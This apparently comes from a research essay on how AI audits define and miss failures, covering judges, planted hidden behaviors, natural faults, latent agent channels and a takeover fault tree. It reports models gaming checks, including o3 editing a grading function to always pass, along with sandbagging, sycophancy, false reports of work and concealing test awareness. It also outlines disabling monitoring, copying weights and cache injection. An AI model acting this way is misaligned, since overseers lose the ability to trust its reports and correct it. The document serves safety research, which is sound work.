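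A second approach is to run two systems on the same input and flag any disagreement, as in the rounding example. Lee and colleagues built this into adaptive stress testing. Their differential version runs two simulators in parallel and looks for the most likely path to a failure that occurs in a new system but not in the old one. They used it to compare ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system then in development, with the system it was meant to replace. They still had to define a failure, but they could use the old system as a standard for which failures mattered.

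Testers could compare a new version of a language model with its predecessor, or compare models from different companies. They wouldn't have to list what might go wrong, but they would have to sort harmless differences from serious ones, because two models rarely give identical answers to an open question. The comparison wouldn't reveal faults that both models share, which are likely if the models learned from similar data or if one learned from the other's output.

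Testers can also use metamorphic testing, which checks whether a system's outputs for related inputs have the relation they should, even when nobody knows the correct outputs. For example, rounding −x should give the negative of rounding x. The formula from the GitHub program breaks this symmetry because it turns 2.5 into 3 but −2.5 into −2. Checking the symmetry finds all 16,777,217 of the formula's differences from Rust, without using Rust. But a function that deletes everything after the decimal point would pass on all four billion inputs, because it makes the same errors on both sides of zero. It would wrongly round 2.9 to 2 and −2.9 to −2.

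For the assistant that gives dangerous medicine doses in Welsh, a tester could ask the same question in English and compare the doses. This would expose the fault even if the tester didn't know the right dose, but it would miss a dose that was wrong in both languages. The tester would also have to think of language as something that shouldn't change the answer, though that is easier than thinking of wrong doses in Welsh.

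*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) tests judges using similar invariances, to detect systems that exploit a judge's weaknesses instead of getting better at the intended task. For example, if a judge's score for an answer rises when only the formatting changes, the score partly measures formatting.

Finally, testers can derive fault categories from logs by having a program group unusual runs and then working out what each group has in common. Barr and colleagues describe related methods that infer a conventional program's rules from its past behavior. The categories come from what happened, so they can include faults that nobody predicted. But this approach treats whatever is common as normal. If an assistant flatters everyone, flattery won't stand out in its logs, and the unusual conversations may be the ones in which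 it disagreed with someone.

| Definition | What it needs | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | A way to detect crashes | Fluent but dangerous advice |
| Two systems disagree | A second system with different faults | A fault that both systems share |
| Broken symmetry | A change to the input that shouldn't matter | A dose that is wrong in every language |
| Categories from logs | Many runs, most of them normal | Flattery in nearly every conversation |

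These definitions have different gaps, so a team can reasonably use several together. None of them would easily catch an agent that leaves something important out of a report. EleutherAI, a research group, found in a retrospective on detecting deception that current definitions work best when a model makes a specific claim that someone can check against what the model believes. Over a long task, an agent may instead deceive by omission or by distorting its reports without making a clearly false statement, which is harder to label and detect.

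### The cost in false alarms

A broader failure definition usually produces more false alarms, and people have to sort through them. How bad this gets depends on how rare the failures are. If a fraction π of transcripts contain a failure, the share of flags that are correct is

TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

where TPR is the share of failures that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. Without a category, GPT-4.1 caught 80% of the manipulation in the experiment and flagged 19% of the benign responses. When half the responses are manipulative, about 81% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are, the figure is about 4%. The more cautious o3 would be right about 14% of the time, but would miss half of the manipulation.

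Hall and Thompson tested newer judges, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on real agent transcripts that METR had labeled by hand. The labels covered reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best judges caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every judge caught one case in which OpenAI's o3 had edited a grading function so that it would always pass.

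These results are much better than those for hidden intentions, but the judges' task was also easier. They were looking for a known kind of misbehavior, and most of the sandbagging came from models that had been told to sandbag, with the instruction later edited out of their reasoning.

Even so, a 5% false-alarm rate creates a lot of review work. If a company checked 100,000 transcripts and 1,000 of them contained sandbagging, the judge would catch about 800, miss 200 and raise 4,950 false alarms, so only about one flag in seven would be real. At five minutes per flag, a person would need about 480 hours to review them all. If only 100 transcripts contained sandbagging, the judge would catch about 80 and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 63 would be real.

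A team can reduce the number of false alarms it reviews by raising the threshold for a flag, but then the judge misses more real problems. Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. They conclude that the judges they tested aren't suitable when catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behavior is on average.

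This estimate doesn't require separating true flags from false ones. In the example, the judge flags 5.75% of transcripts. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates (80% minus 5%) gives 1%, the true rate. But when the behavior is rare, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. Using 5.5% instead of 5% would give about 0.3%. The method also works only for behavior the judge can already recognize.

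### Reading transcripts without the scoring list

The most direct way to check a failure definition is to have people read transcripts that the search did not flag. They can't read every transcript by hand, which is why CAISI, a US government center, turned to AI reviewers (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*). But a modest random sample can reveal a lot about common failures.

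The sample has to be random. If it contains only the transcripts that the judge scored with the least certainty, readers will see only the kinds of behavior that the judge already partly detects. Readers also shouldn't see the scoring list or the judge's scores beforehand, since a list of ten failures encourages them to look for those ten. They can write down in their own words anything they wouldn't want the system to do, and compare their notes with the list afterwards. When they find a problem that the judge didn't flag, either the list covers it and the judge missed it, or the list doesn't cover it and the definition has a gap.

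A sample of 60 transcripts has about a 95% chance of including a behavior that occurs in 5% of them. If readers find nothing wrong in 300 unflagged transcripts, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the unflagged transcripts contain a failure they would have recognized. Samples of these sizes would be enough to catch something like GPT-4o's sycophancy, if it was common. As with samples of real use, finding nothing wrong is only weak evidence that rare catastrophes won't happen.

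The sample also gives a rough estimate of how many failures the judge misses. Suppose a search produces 100,000 transcripts and the judge flags 200, of which 150 are real failures. Readers then find two failures in a random 500 of the 99,800 transcripts it didn't flag. This suggests that the judge missed about 400 failures and caught only about 27% of the total. Because the estimate rests on just two cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. Even 76% would be worth knowing if the team had assumed that the judge caught nearly everything.

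Readers have blind spots too. They may enjoy flattery as much as ChatGPT's users did, and they can't spot a wrong medicine dose without knowing the right one. It helps to choose some readers who know the subject and some who know how the developer wants the system to behave, and to have at least two people read each transcript separately. Sometimes a reader can only say that something feels off. The team should decide before the reading starts how to respond to that, such as by collecting more similar transcripts or delaying the release until someone can explain the feeling.

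## Finding which limit caused a miss

When users or readers find a failure that a search missed, the developers can use the failing input to test the parts of the search one at a time.

1. Look for the failure in the transcripts and flags that the search has already produced.
2. Try to write the whole triggering input in the search's input language. If nobody can, the language excluded it.
3. Run the input and show the failing transcripts to the original judge, with its original instructions. If the judge flags them, the search was too narrow. If it doesn't, the failure definition was at fault, or the judge misapplied it.
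4. Estimate how often the search would have produced the input, whatever the judge did, because a miss can have two causes.

Step 1 is needed because a search can find a failure that its final report leaves out. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to openly sabotage work at Anthropic. Bowman then audited these and two harmless models without knowing which were which. The scores and summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the automated report and the average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Bowman identified all five models correctly within two hours, largely by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

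Averages hide rare failures, since 20 of 2,000 transcripts scoring 9 instead of 2 would raise the average by only 0.07. In this experiment even the harmless models behaved erratically, which obscured the signal. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated audit would have succeeded if it had used the better-behaved production model for comparison. The rule for combining scores is in effect part of the definition of failure, and it can discard a failure that the judge caught.

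### One missed failure and four diagnoses

Suppose an AI agent handles appointments for a clinic. A patient asks to move an appointment, the booking system doesn't respond in time, and the agent tells the patient that the new time is confirmed. The patient arrives and has no appointment. The developer had run 50,000 audits before release, and none of the flagged cases resembled this one.

The team starts by trying to write the incident as a test. If the incident involved a timeout but the simulated booking system can only accept or refuse a request, the team can't write the test, and the search could not have found the failure. Testing a refusal instead isn't enough, since the agent might handle refusals well. After adding timeouts to the input language, the team should still carry out the remaining steps, because the judge might have missed the failure even if the search had produced it.

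If the team can write the incident as a test, it runs the test many times, because an agent that fails 40% of the time will still pass five runs in a row about 8% of the time. If the agent under test passes 100 runs in a row, the test probably leaves out something that mattered, such as the length of the delay or the exact version of the model, and the team has to re-examine the input language.

The team also needs to know which details matter, because the search didn't have to produce this exact conversation to find the fault. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called CHIVE that tests this by editing a prompt, sampling 30 new responses and measuring how often the behavior still occurs. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B wrongly said in 26 of 30 responses that a function called randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually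 returns 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. So a search could probably have found the fault with other code that had similarly misleading names. In the clinic's case, edits might show that the patient's name and the date make no difference, but that the agent rarely fails if the booking system returns an error message instead of timing out. The trigger would then be any rescheduling request that ends in a timeout.

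Next, the team runs the original judge on the 40 failing transcripts. It should also run the judge on the 60 in which the agent behaved well, since a judge that flags everything would otherwise seem to pass. Finally, the team counts how many of the 50,000 stored transcripts contain the trigger. Multiplying that count by the agent's 40% failure rate and the judge's detection rate gives the expected number of flags.

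| Diagnosis | Timeouts in 50,000 audits | Failures flagged, out of 40 | Expected flags | Chance of at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the language | none possible | any | 0 | 0 |
| Search too narrow | 2 | 36 | 0.72 | about 51% |
| Definition at fault | 500 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Both at fault | 2 | 1 | 0.02 | about 2% |

If the search was too narrow, the judge would have flagged the failure but few transcripts contained it, and the team should add seeds in which bookings time out. If the definition was at fault, the search probably produced the failure about 200 times without the judge flagging it. The team can then add a sentence about false confirmations to the judge's instructions and have the judge reread the same 40 transcripts. If it now flags most of them, the definition had left the failure out, as happened with GPT-4o's sycophancy. If it still flags none, the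 judge can't recognize the failure, perhaps because it doesn't compare the agent's message with the booking log, and the team needs a different judge.

A miss with two causes is easy to misdiagnose. The judge flags only 1 of the 40 failures, so a team that stops at step 3 will blame the definition. If the team improves the judge until it flags 36 of the 40, then runs another 50,000 audits, the search will still produce only about two timeouts, so there is a 49% chance that the new audits will also find nothing. The team could then easily conclude that the fault has gone away, although nobody has changed the agent. Making timeouts a hundred times more common would give about two flags with the original judge and about 72 with the improved one.

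The count of two timeouts is only a rough guide, since the expected number could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7. If the stored transcripts contain no timeouts, the team knows only that the timeout rate is probably below 6 in 100,000. It can estimate lower rates in stages. If one audit in 200 involves moving an appointment, and one in 500 of those includes a timeout, the overall rate is one in 100,000. To measure the second rate, the team can run a few thousand audits that all start from a request to move an appointment. It should use the original auditor model, because a newer one will behave differently.

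### What planted faults add

A real incident gives a team one case, usually with an unknown cause. When researchers plant a fault, they know what it is before the audit begins, and often which inputs trigger it. They can build a control model without the fault, repeat the audit from the same starting point, and change one part of the search at a time. If the success rate changes, that part affects whether the audit finds the fault.

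Anthropic first did this with four human teams, who investigated a model with a hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes that objective as exploiting the biases of reward models (the models that score responses during training) while hiding this behavior. But a person who has learned the objective can't repeat the exercise. In July 2025, Anthropic replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can start afresh as often as researchers like.

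This investigator could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which try to show what is happening inside a model. To win, it had to identify the hidden goal, not just notice, for example, that the target recommended bottled water too often. A single investigator won 13% of the time, and Anthropic says it tended to fixate on early hypotheses.

By turn 30 of a transcript that Anthropic published, an investigator had attributed the target's odd behavior to a commercial bias. It revised this explanation only at about turn 130, after searching the training data and finding a fictional study of reward-model biases. Another hundred turns of chatting might not have had the same effect. The investigator continued for about 650 more turns and ended with a list of 139 supposed behaviors, some of which, such as preferring long answers, are common in language models.

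Anthropic raised the success rate to 42% by running many investigator agents in parallel and combining their findings. The agents had the same target and the same kinds of tools, so the change mainly reduced search bias. An agent that settles on the wrong idea early spends the rest of its run testing it, while several agents will probably start with different ideas.

If each run has an independent 13% chance of success, four runs have a 43% chance of including at least one success, and ten have a 75% chance. Combining many runs succeeded only 42% of the time, which suggests that the investigators often fixated on the same wrong ideas, or that correct findings got lost when they were combined.

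Another of Anthropic's agents looked for concerning behavior in general and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. It produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to review, so the result depends partly on that person's judgment. Anthropic cautions that it developed the investigator on the same game it used for the test, so the investigator's success rate may be unrepresentative.

### AuditBench

A single planted fault can't show whether a method works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some are easy to see, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

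Each of the 14 behaviors was planted in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on fictional documents that describe it. Each model was then trained not to confess, using one of two methods. The first used examples of responses that reveal nothing, and the second, called KTO, also trained the model away from responses that confess. This gave four training combinations for each behavior, or 56 models in total.

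An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behavior. Some of the average success rates were:

| Tools available besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |
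| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

With prefilling, the investigator writes the start of the target's reply. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message, and with text completion, it continues plain text. In the helper versions, another model writes a varied set of prompts for the technique and runs them all. The investigator could use the same technique with or without the helper, so the gain of roughly 17 to 23 points came from a wider search. Without a helper, investigators did not use text completion at all in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

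User sampling can also direct a search toward a narrow trigger. Investigators with ordinary chat could have claimed to work at Anthropic, but they rarely discovered that one model favored Anthropic researchers. When the tool had that model write user messages, it wrote as users who said they worked there. With the helper version of the tool, investigators found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on the other.

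Petri's summaries shifted the search toward different behaviors without improving it overall. Investigators who had the summaries found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with ordinary chat, but found a bias toward animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this partly to the default seeds, which concentrate on high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. Investigators who read the summaries also questioned the target only about a third as often.

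Some misses came from misjudging the evidence rather than from searching too narrowly. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described exactly this, but the investigators mistook it for sycophancy, so generating more prompts would not have helped much.

Investigators' success depended heavily on how the fault was trained into the model. Averaged over all the tools, they succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but 22.2% of the time on models that learned from conversations and had KTO training. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models, probably because continuing a document resembles their training. On the hardest group, 9 of 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A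 team that tested only on document-trained models would have greatly overestimated its tools.

### Detecting a tendency without its trigger

All these methods have to find an input that triggers the fault. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this search in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They train the model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior but let only a small random share of its trainable parameters change. If the model already has the tendency, this limited training should produce the behavior more easily than in a model that has to learn it from scratch.

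One measure is the behavior's score after limited training divided by its score after unrestricted training. For example, if the scores are 32 and 50, the ratio is 0.64. The ratio means little alone because some behaviors are easier to learn than others, so it should be compared with the ratio for another model or an unrelated behavior.

In a controlled test, researchers built five small models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their responses. For instance, one left out obvious risks and another endorsed faulty reasoning. Ten existing attacks revealed no difference between these models and controls without the fault. Training 5% of the parameters on 450 examples, none of which contained the trigger, separated every model from its control. When the researchers compared the models with one another instead, this training method identified the right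 behavior for every model except the one that left tasks unfinished.

The examples don't have to match the hidden behavior exactly. For an AuditBench model that was skeptical of AI regulation, Kane and colleagues used responses that dismissed a developer's internal safety checks. With related examples, the method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were built on.

The auditor doesn't need to know or find the trigger, so neither the input language nor the search prior has to include it. The method might help even with a trigger that no search could find, like the one in the hash program, though these experiments used only ordinary phrases and situations as triggers. It depends heavily on the failure definition because someone has to supply examples of the suspected behavior. It also doesn't reveal the trigger, so it is harder to tell whether the behavior would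 matter in use. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often it misses a fault or raises a false alarm. The share of parameters also matters, because the model learns nothing if the share is too small, and a model without the tendency catches up if it is too large.

### How far results on planted faults carry

AuditBench's faults are all behaviors that people thought of and described, so its success rates are averages that leave out any fault nobody has thought of. Adding more planted faults would make the averages more precise without changing this.

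The investigators also know that there is a fault to find, which a real auditor wouldn't. AuditBench instructs them to find "the planted behavior," and the investigator in Anthropic's transcript begins its notes by recording that the target has "intentional alignment issues." This gives them good reason to keep looking after an hour of normal conversation, which might be enough to end a real audit. All 56 AuditBench models have a planted fault, so the success rates don't show how often an investigator would accuse a model that had none. An investigator could make that mistake with the two harmless models in the sabotage experiment, but two are too few to measure how often it happens.

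The scoring also helps the investigator, who gets ten guesses and can be wrong on nine without penalty. In a real audit, people would have to check all ten without knowing whether any was right. The written description can also make the score too low, because an investigator gets no credit for finding a genuine problem that the model had before the planting.

It is hard to say whether planted faults are easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model for one narrow behavior can leave traces that interpretability tools pick up. But they also trained their models to deny the behavior, which could make it harder to find than the many natural faults that models don't conceal.

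A low score on planted faults is more informative than a high one. If an agent often misses faults that people can describe in a sentence, even when it knows a fault is there, nobody should rely on it to find stranger faults without being told they exist. A high score shows that the agent finds faults like the planted ones, but not that it would find a fault no one has thought of.

### Faults that nobody planted

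Researchers can also test a search on faults that arose naturally. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated search to collect more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in publicly available models. For example, one model answered in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Judging was a problem here too, because an early version of the judge counted putting ice on skin as advice to self-harm.

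Two of these natural faults served as tests for other methods. Kane and colleagues took one from this collection, in which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the trainable parameters, their ratio was 0.64 for this behavior. It was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that the search had failed to provoke. They also detected Gemma's known tendency to express distress in long conversations.

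Karvonen and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they tested three interpretability tools that had helped auditors find planted faults. An agent read a transcript containing a natural behavior and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change that behavior. None of the tools made the agent's predictions better than they were with the transcript alone. This is a reason not to assume that success on planted faults will carry over to natural ones. It doesn't prove that the tools fail on natural faults in general, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a fault. Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviors they tested were simpler than those that matter in safety assessments.

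OpenAI has come closest to repeating a missed search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an older model, remove everything after a certain user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then looks for new kinds of misbehavior. They report that this would have found "calculator hacking," a new form of reward hacking in GPT-5.1, before the model's release. The fault arose naturally, and the method starts from a broad sample of real use instead of a list of scenarios. But OpenAI already knew about the fault when it reported this test, which may have influenced the audit's design.

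The same study shows how to separate causes when the fault is natural. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. A sample of 50,000 real responses would contain about 18 cases, while a simulated sample of that size would have a 43% chance of containing none. To find out why, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. This kept the users' requests the same, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment, for example from tools that behaved differently. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the largest error for any kind of misbehavior would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The gap was thus closer to a limit of the input language than to a narrow choice of conversations, and sampling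 more conversations would not have closed it.

Natural faults don't fully solve the problem of faults that nobody has conceived of, because researchers can test only on faults that someone has already found. They can still avoid designing a search around the answers if they fix its seeds, auditor and judge before release, then run the diagnosis on every failure that people later discover. In a version of this, Williams and colleagues check after release whether new audits have found any important kind of misbehavior missing from their original list. The failures in such a test are new to the search, but somebody still had to notice them. If the clinic's agent had confirmed appointments that patients then forgot about, the team might never have had an incident to diagnose.

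## Which limit the incomprehension argument depends on

If nobody ever notices a failure, nobody can find out why a search missed it. According to the incomprehension argument, some catastrophic failures will stay unnoticed until it is too late, because people who don't understand AI systems won't know what to test for. This can mean three different things, one for each limit on a search:

- The language version: a search can't express an input that nobody has imagined.
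- The prior version: a search can express the input but will almost never try it, because nobody understands the system well enough to direct the search there.
- The definition version: a search may run the input and produce the failure, but nobody will recognize it as one.

Each version needs a premise that the others don't, and an objection that defeats one can leave the other two standing.

### Inputs that nobody imagined

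The language version is false for a model that produces a single response to a text, because a program can write any text, including texts no person has thought of.

The language version of the argument could become true if AI systems start taking inputs other than text. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts to assess how oversight of AI might weaken. In a summary of the work, Taylor notes that current AI systems store memories and communicate with each other in text, but that future ones might store memories in formats that are harder to interpret.

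Researchers have already built systems in which agents exchange internal data. As a language model reads, each of its layers stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token, and uses them to process later tokens. These lists make up the KV cache. When agents communicate in text, the receiver processes the message from scratch, and the rest of what the sender computed is lost. In LatentMAS, a system described in *KVMARK* (2026), the sender hands over its whole cache, and the receiver continues as if it had done the computation itself. Copies of one model can share caches directly, while different models generally need a learned translation between their caches, according to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026).

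A cache can take far more forms than a text. In the publicly available model Qwen3-8B, the cache contains 73,728 numbers per token, or about 1.2 million bits at the usual precision, while choosing one token from the model's vocabulary takes about 17 bits. Most possible caches therefore correspond to no text, and a search that can send the receiver only text can't produce them.

However, testers with access to the channel can write to it without interpreting the numbers it carries. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, replaced the caches that agents pass to each other. In one experiment, the sender had a list pairing four made-up names with four made-up words. The receiver had only a question about which name went with a certain word, so it needed the sender's cache to answer. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of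 three rounds. With a cache made from a list that didn't contain the answer, it got 23% to 25% right, about what guessing would achieve. When the researchers inserted a specific false message by substituting the cache from a different question, about 64% of the receiver's answers matched the answer to that other question.

In other experiments, Cheng and colleagues filled the cache with random numbers, and the receiver's accuracy fell sharply. A random search of caches would therefore mostly test how an agent handles nonsense. Access to the cache solves the language problem, but the search then needs a prior that favors meaningful caches.

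Testers may not need to write to the channel. In these experiments, the cache depends only on what the sender has read. If the system under test is the whole team of agents, the cache is an internal step. A search that can express every text the team could receive can then indirectly produce every cache the team would exchange. The search would still miss caches from outside the team, such as those from another company's agents or an attacker.

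Outside testers may also struggle to get access. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark to detect whether anyone has altered a cache on its way between agents. That should help against attackers, but an agent that rejected altered caches would presumably also reject those altered by a tester, unless the developer cooperated.

If testers do get access, they might eventually be able to write internal states in ordinary words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another model's internal activations and a second to turn the description back into activations. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped it discover that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. However, the method works on activations rather than caches, and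 a search that relied on it would favor states that words can describe.

The hardest case is a channel that nobody knows about, such as an undocumented connection that an AI system might add when designing another. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a 2025 demonstration in which two agents switched to an acoustic protocol after detecting a machine at the other end. Testers who listed only human speech as an input would have missed this protocol. But they could discover it by recording everything that reaches the system, without understanding what the system does with those inputs. The language version therefore depends much more on access and good records than on understanding.

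### What human understanding adds to the search

Any search with a limited budget will almost never try some of the inputs it can express, so the prior version is always true to some degree. It supports the incomprehension argument only if human understanding would have directed the search to the failure.

If experts who understood the system would have tried the failing inputs a hundred times as often as the machine, finding the fault without their understanding takes a hundred times as many tests on average. Losing that understanding makes no difference if the experts would have chosen much the same tests as the machine.

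Machines can exploit a system's structure without human understanding to guide them. Software testers use programs called fuzzers, which randomly change inputs and keep the changed inputs that make the tested program run a new part of its code. In 2014, the security researcher Michał Zalewski ran his fuzzer on a program that reads images, starting from a file containing only the word "hello." After about six hours, it had produced a valid JPEG image without being given any information about the format.

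Some attacks on language models use similar guidance, which requires access to the model's internals. A program estimates how replacing each token in a prompt would change the probability of a harmful reply, tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. The resulting prompts often include gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to write, and researchers usually can't explain why it works.

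In other cases, human understanding doesn't help. Someone who reads the hash program's code still can't work out which input will crash it.

People may also have less understanding to lose than the argument assumes. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed" and says that people can't fully understand a description of what it does overall. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he has access that outsiders lack. If even developers don't understand their models' inner workings, their tests must rest largely on what they know about the models' behavior. They could keep learning about that behavior after AI systems took over most of the research.

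The best reason to accept the premise is that the ideas used in automated searches come from people. People write most of the seeds for tools like Petri, and a model that writes seeds has learned largely from human text. The model can combine human ideas in new ways but may rarely try a situation that people have had no reason to describe. For example, an agent might misbehave only when its tool results arrive at particular intervals. People and models would probably both neglect to test this because few texts mention anything like it. Someone who knew how the agent used timing might test it right away.

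The supply of ideas may also be shrinking. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* argues that people are adopting words that language models favor, in both speech and writing, and that this is narrowing the range of words and concepts. New models would then learn from people whose ideas came partly from older models. Models may also develop concepts that people don't share, although Taylor reports that experts disagree about how far this will go and how much it will matter. If it goes far, failures might depend on distinctions that have no name in any human language, and a search based on human ideas would be poorly suited to finding them.

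Unlike the fuzzer, a search for a rare dangerous tendency may get no feedback and so have to rely only on its starting ideas.

It is hard to tell how well machines would direct a search alone, because people still take part in most AI research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has said that its staff set the research priorities and judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

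An experiment could test the premise more directly. Some testers would write seeds with access to everything researchers know about a model's inner workings. Others would know only how the model had behaved, and an AI agent would write seeds with no human help. All the seeds would get the same number of runs. If the premise is right, the testers with inside knowledge should find serious failures that the others miss. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is the closest existing evidence, but it counts only somewhat against the premise because its agents were fixing known failures.

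For now, the premise seems half right. Searches depend on human ideas, but people can have the right idea without understanding how a system works, as OpenAI's staff did when they worried about sycophancy.

### Counting deaths

None of these replies helps if a search produces a failure that nobody recognizes. The obvious answer to the definition version of the argument is to define failure by the harm itself, such as deaths or crashes, which people can count without knowing what caused them.

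*Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) mentions drug development as an area that seems to rely on trial and error, with little understanding of mechanisms. Researchers can still find out whether a drug is deadly by giving it to a random half of the patients in a trial, giving the other half a placebo, and comparing deaths between the two groups.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why the choice of definition matters. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those heartbeats, so many expected the drugs to save lives. The trial studied 1,498 patients whose irregular heartbeats had responded to one of the drugs in a preliminary phase. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died, compared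 with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The drugs worked if failure was defined by a precursor, irregular heartbeats, but defining it by an outcome, death, showed that they were dangerous without anyone needing to know why.

Testers can use outcome definitions for many of the ordinary harms an AI agent could do. For example, they can give the agent a copy of a company's database and check afterwards whether the data are still there.

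Nobody can let an engineered pandemic run its course to see whether a model would cause one, and if people permanently lost control of an AI system, they would learn the result too late to use it. Simulating a catastrophe would still require a theory of how it would unfold, because the simulation's designers have to decide how governments, power companies and other AI systems would respond.

Tests for catastrophic failures therefore have to use precursor definitions. AISI, for example, measures "precursor" skills, which it describes as upstream of hazardous capabilities such as self-replication. But a precursor is useful only if it is connected to the harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that capability scores are inputs to an estimate of risk, not measurements of harm. Their priorities for future work include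 validated methods for estimating real-world risk from laboratory results. A model might get a worse score and be safer, much as the heart patients had better readings and died more often.

### Working back from a catastrophe to a test

Safety engineers can find precursors using fault tree analysis, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines as tracing an undesired "top event" back to its root causes. At each step, they ask which causes could produce the event, and whether one is enough or several must occur together. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) identify the method's first large-scale use as a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, which estimated the probability of a catastrophic accident from the probabilities of smaller events.

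A scenario from Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, gives a top event to start from. An AI system becomes much more capable than its developers realize. It disables their monitoring, acquires money and computers elsewhere, hampers competing AI projects, and eventually secures its own power and maintenance. The top event is that people can no longer correct, replace or shut down the system. One way to work back from it is as follows:

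1. For the top event to happen, the system must be running on computers that people can't switch off, and people must have failed to act while they still could. Both are necessary.
2. People might fail to act because their monitoring gives no warning, or because they ignore the warning. Either is enough.
3. Monitoring might give no warning because the system has tricked the AI models that watch it, edited the monitoring code, or learned to disguise its reasoning. Again, any one of these is enough.
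4. A test can check for edits to the monitoring code. A tester gives an agent a routine research task, leaves the monitoring settings within its reach, and has the monitor interrupt its work from time to time. The test counts as a failure if the agent reduces what the monitor records without permission.

A search can use that last sentence as its failure definition, and a judge could apply it by comparing the settings before and after each run. But choosing it depended on several beliefs about AI systems, which the table lists for the edit to the monitoring code and for two other possible precursors.

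| Precursor in a test | Why it would matter | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits the monitoring code | It would also do so to escape real oversight | It misunderstood the task and thought the monitor was broken |
| The agent copies its weights to another server | It could do so outside the test and keep running there | Real security measures would stop it |
| The agent disguises its reasoning | People would miss the only warning they had | Its actions would still give it away |

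The tree can also leave out a branch. Jackson and colleagues explain that classical risk assessment assumes people can largely identify in advance how a system might fail, and argue that this assumption fits the most advanced AI systems poorly. In the example, people might gradually hand control to the system because it is useful, without any tampering. A search for edited monitoring code would then find nothing, even though the top event was becoming more likely.

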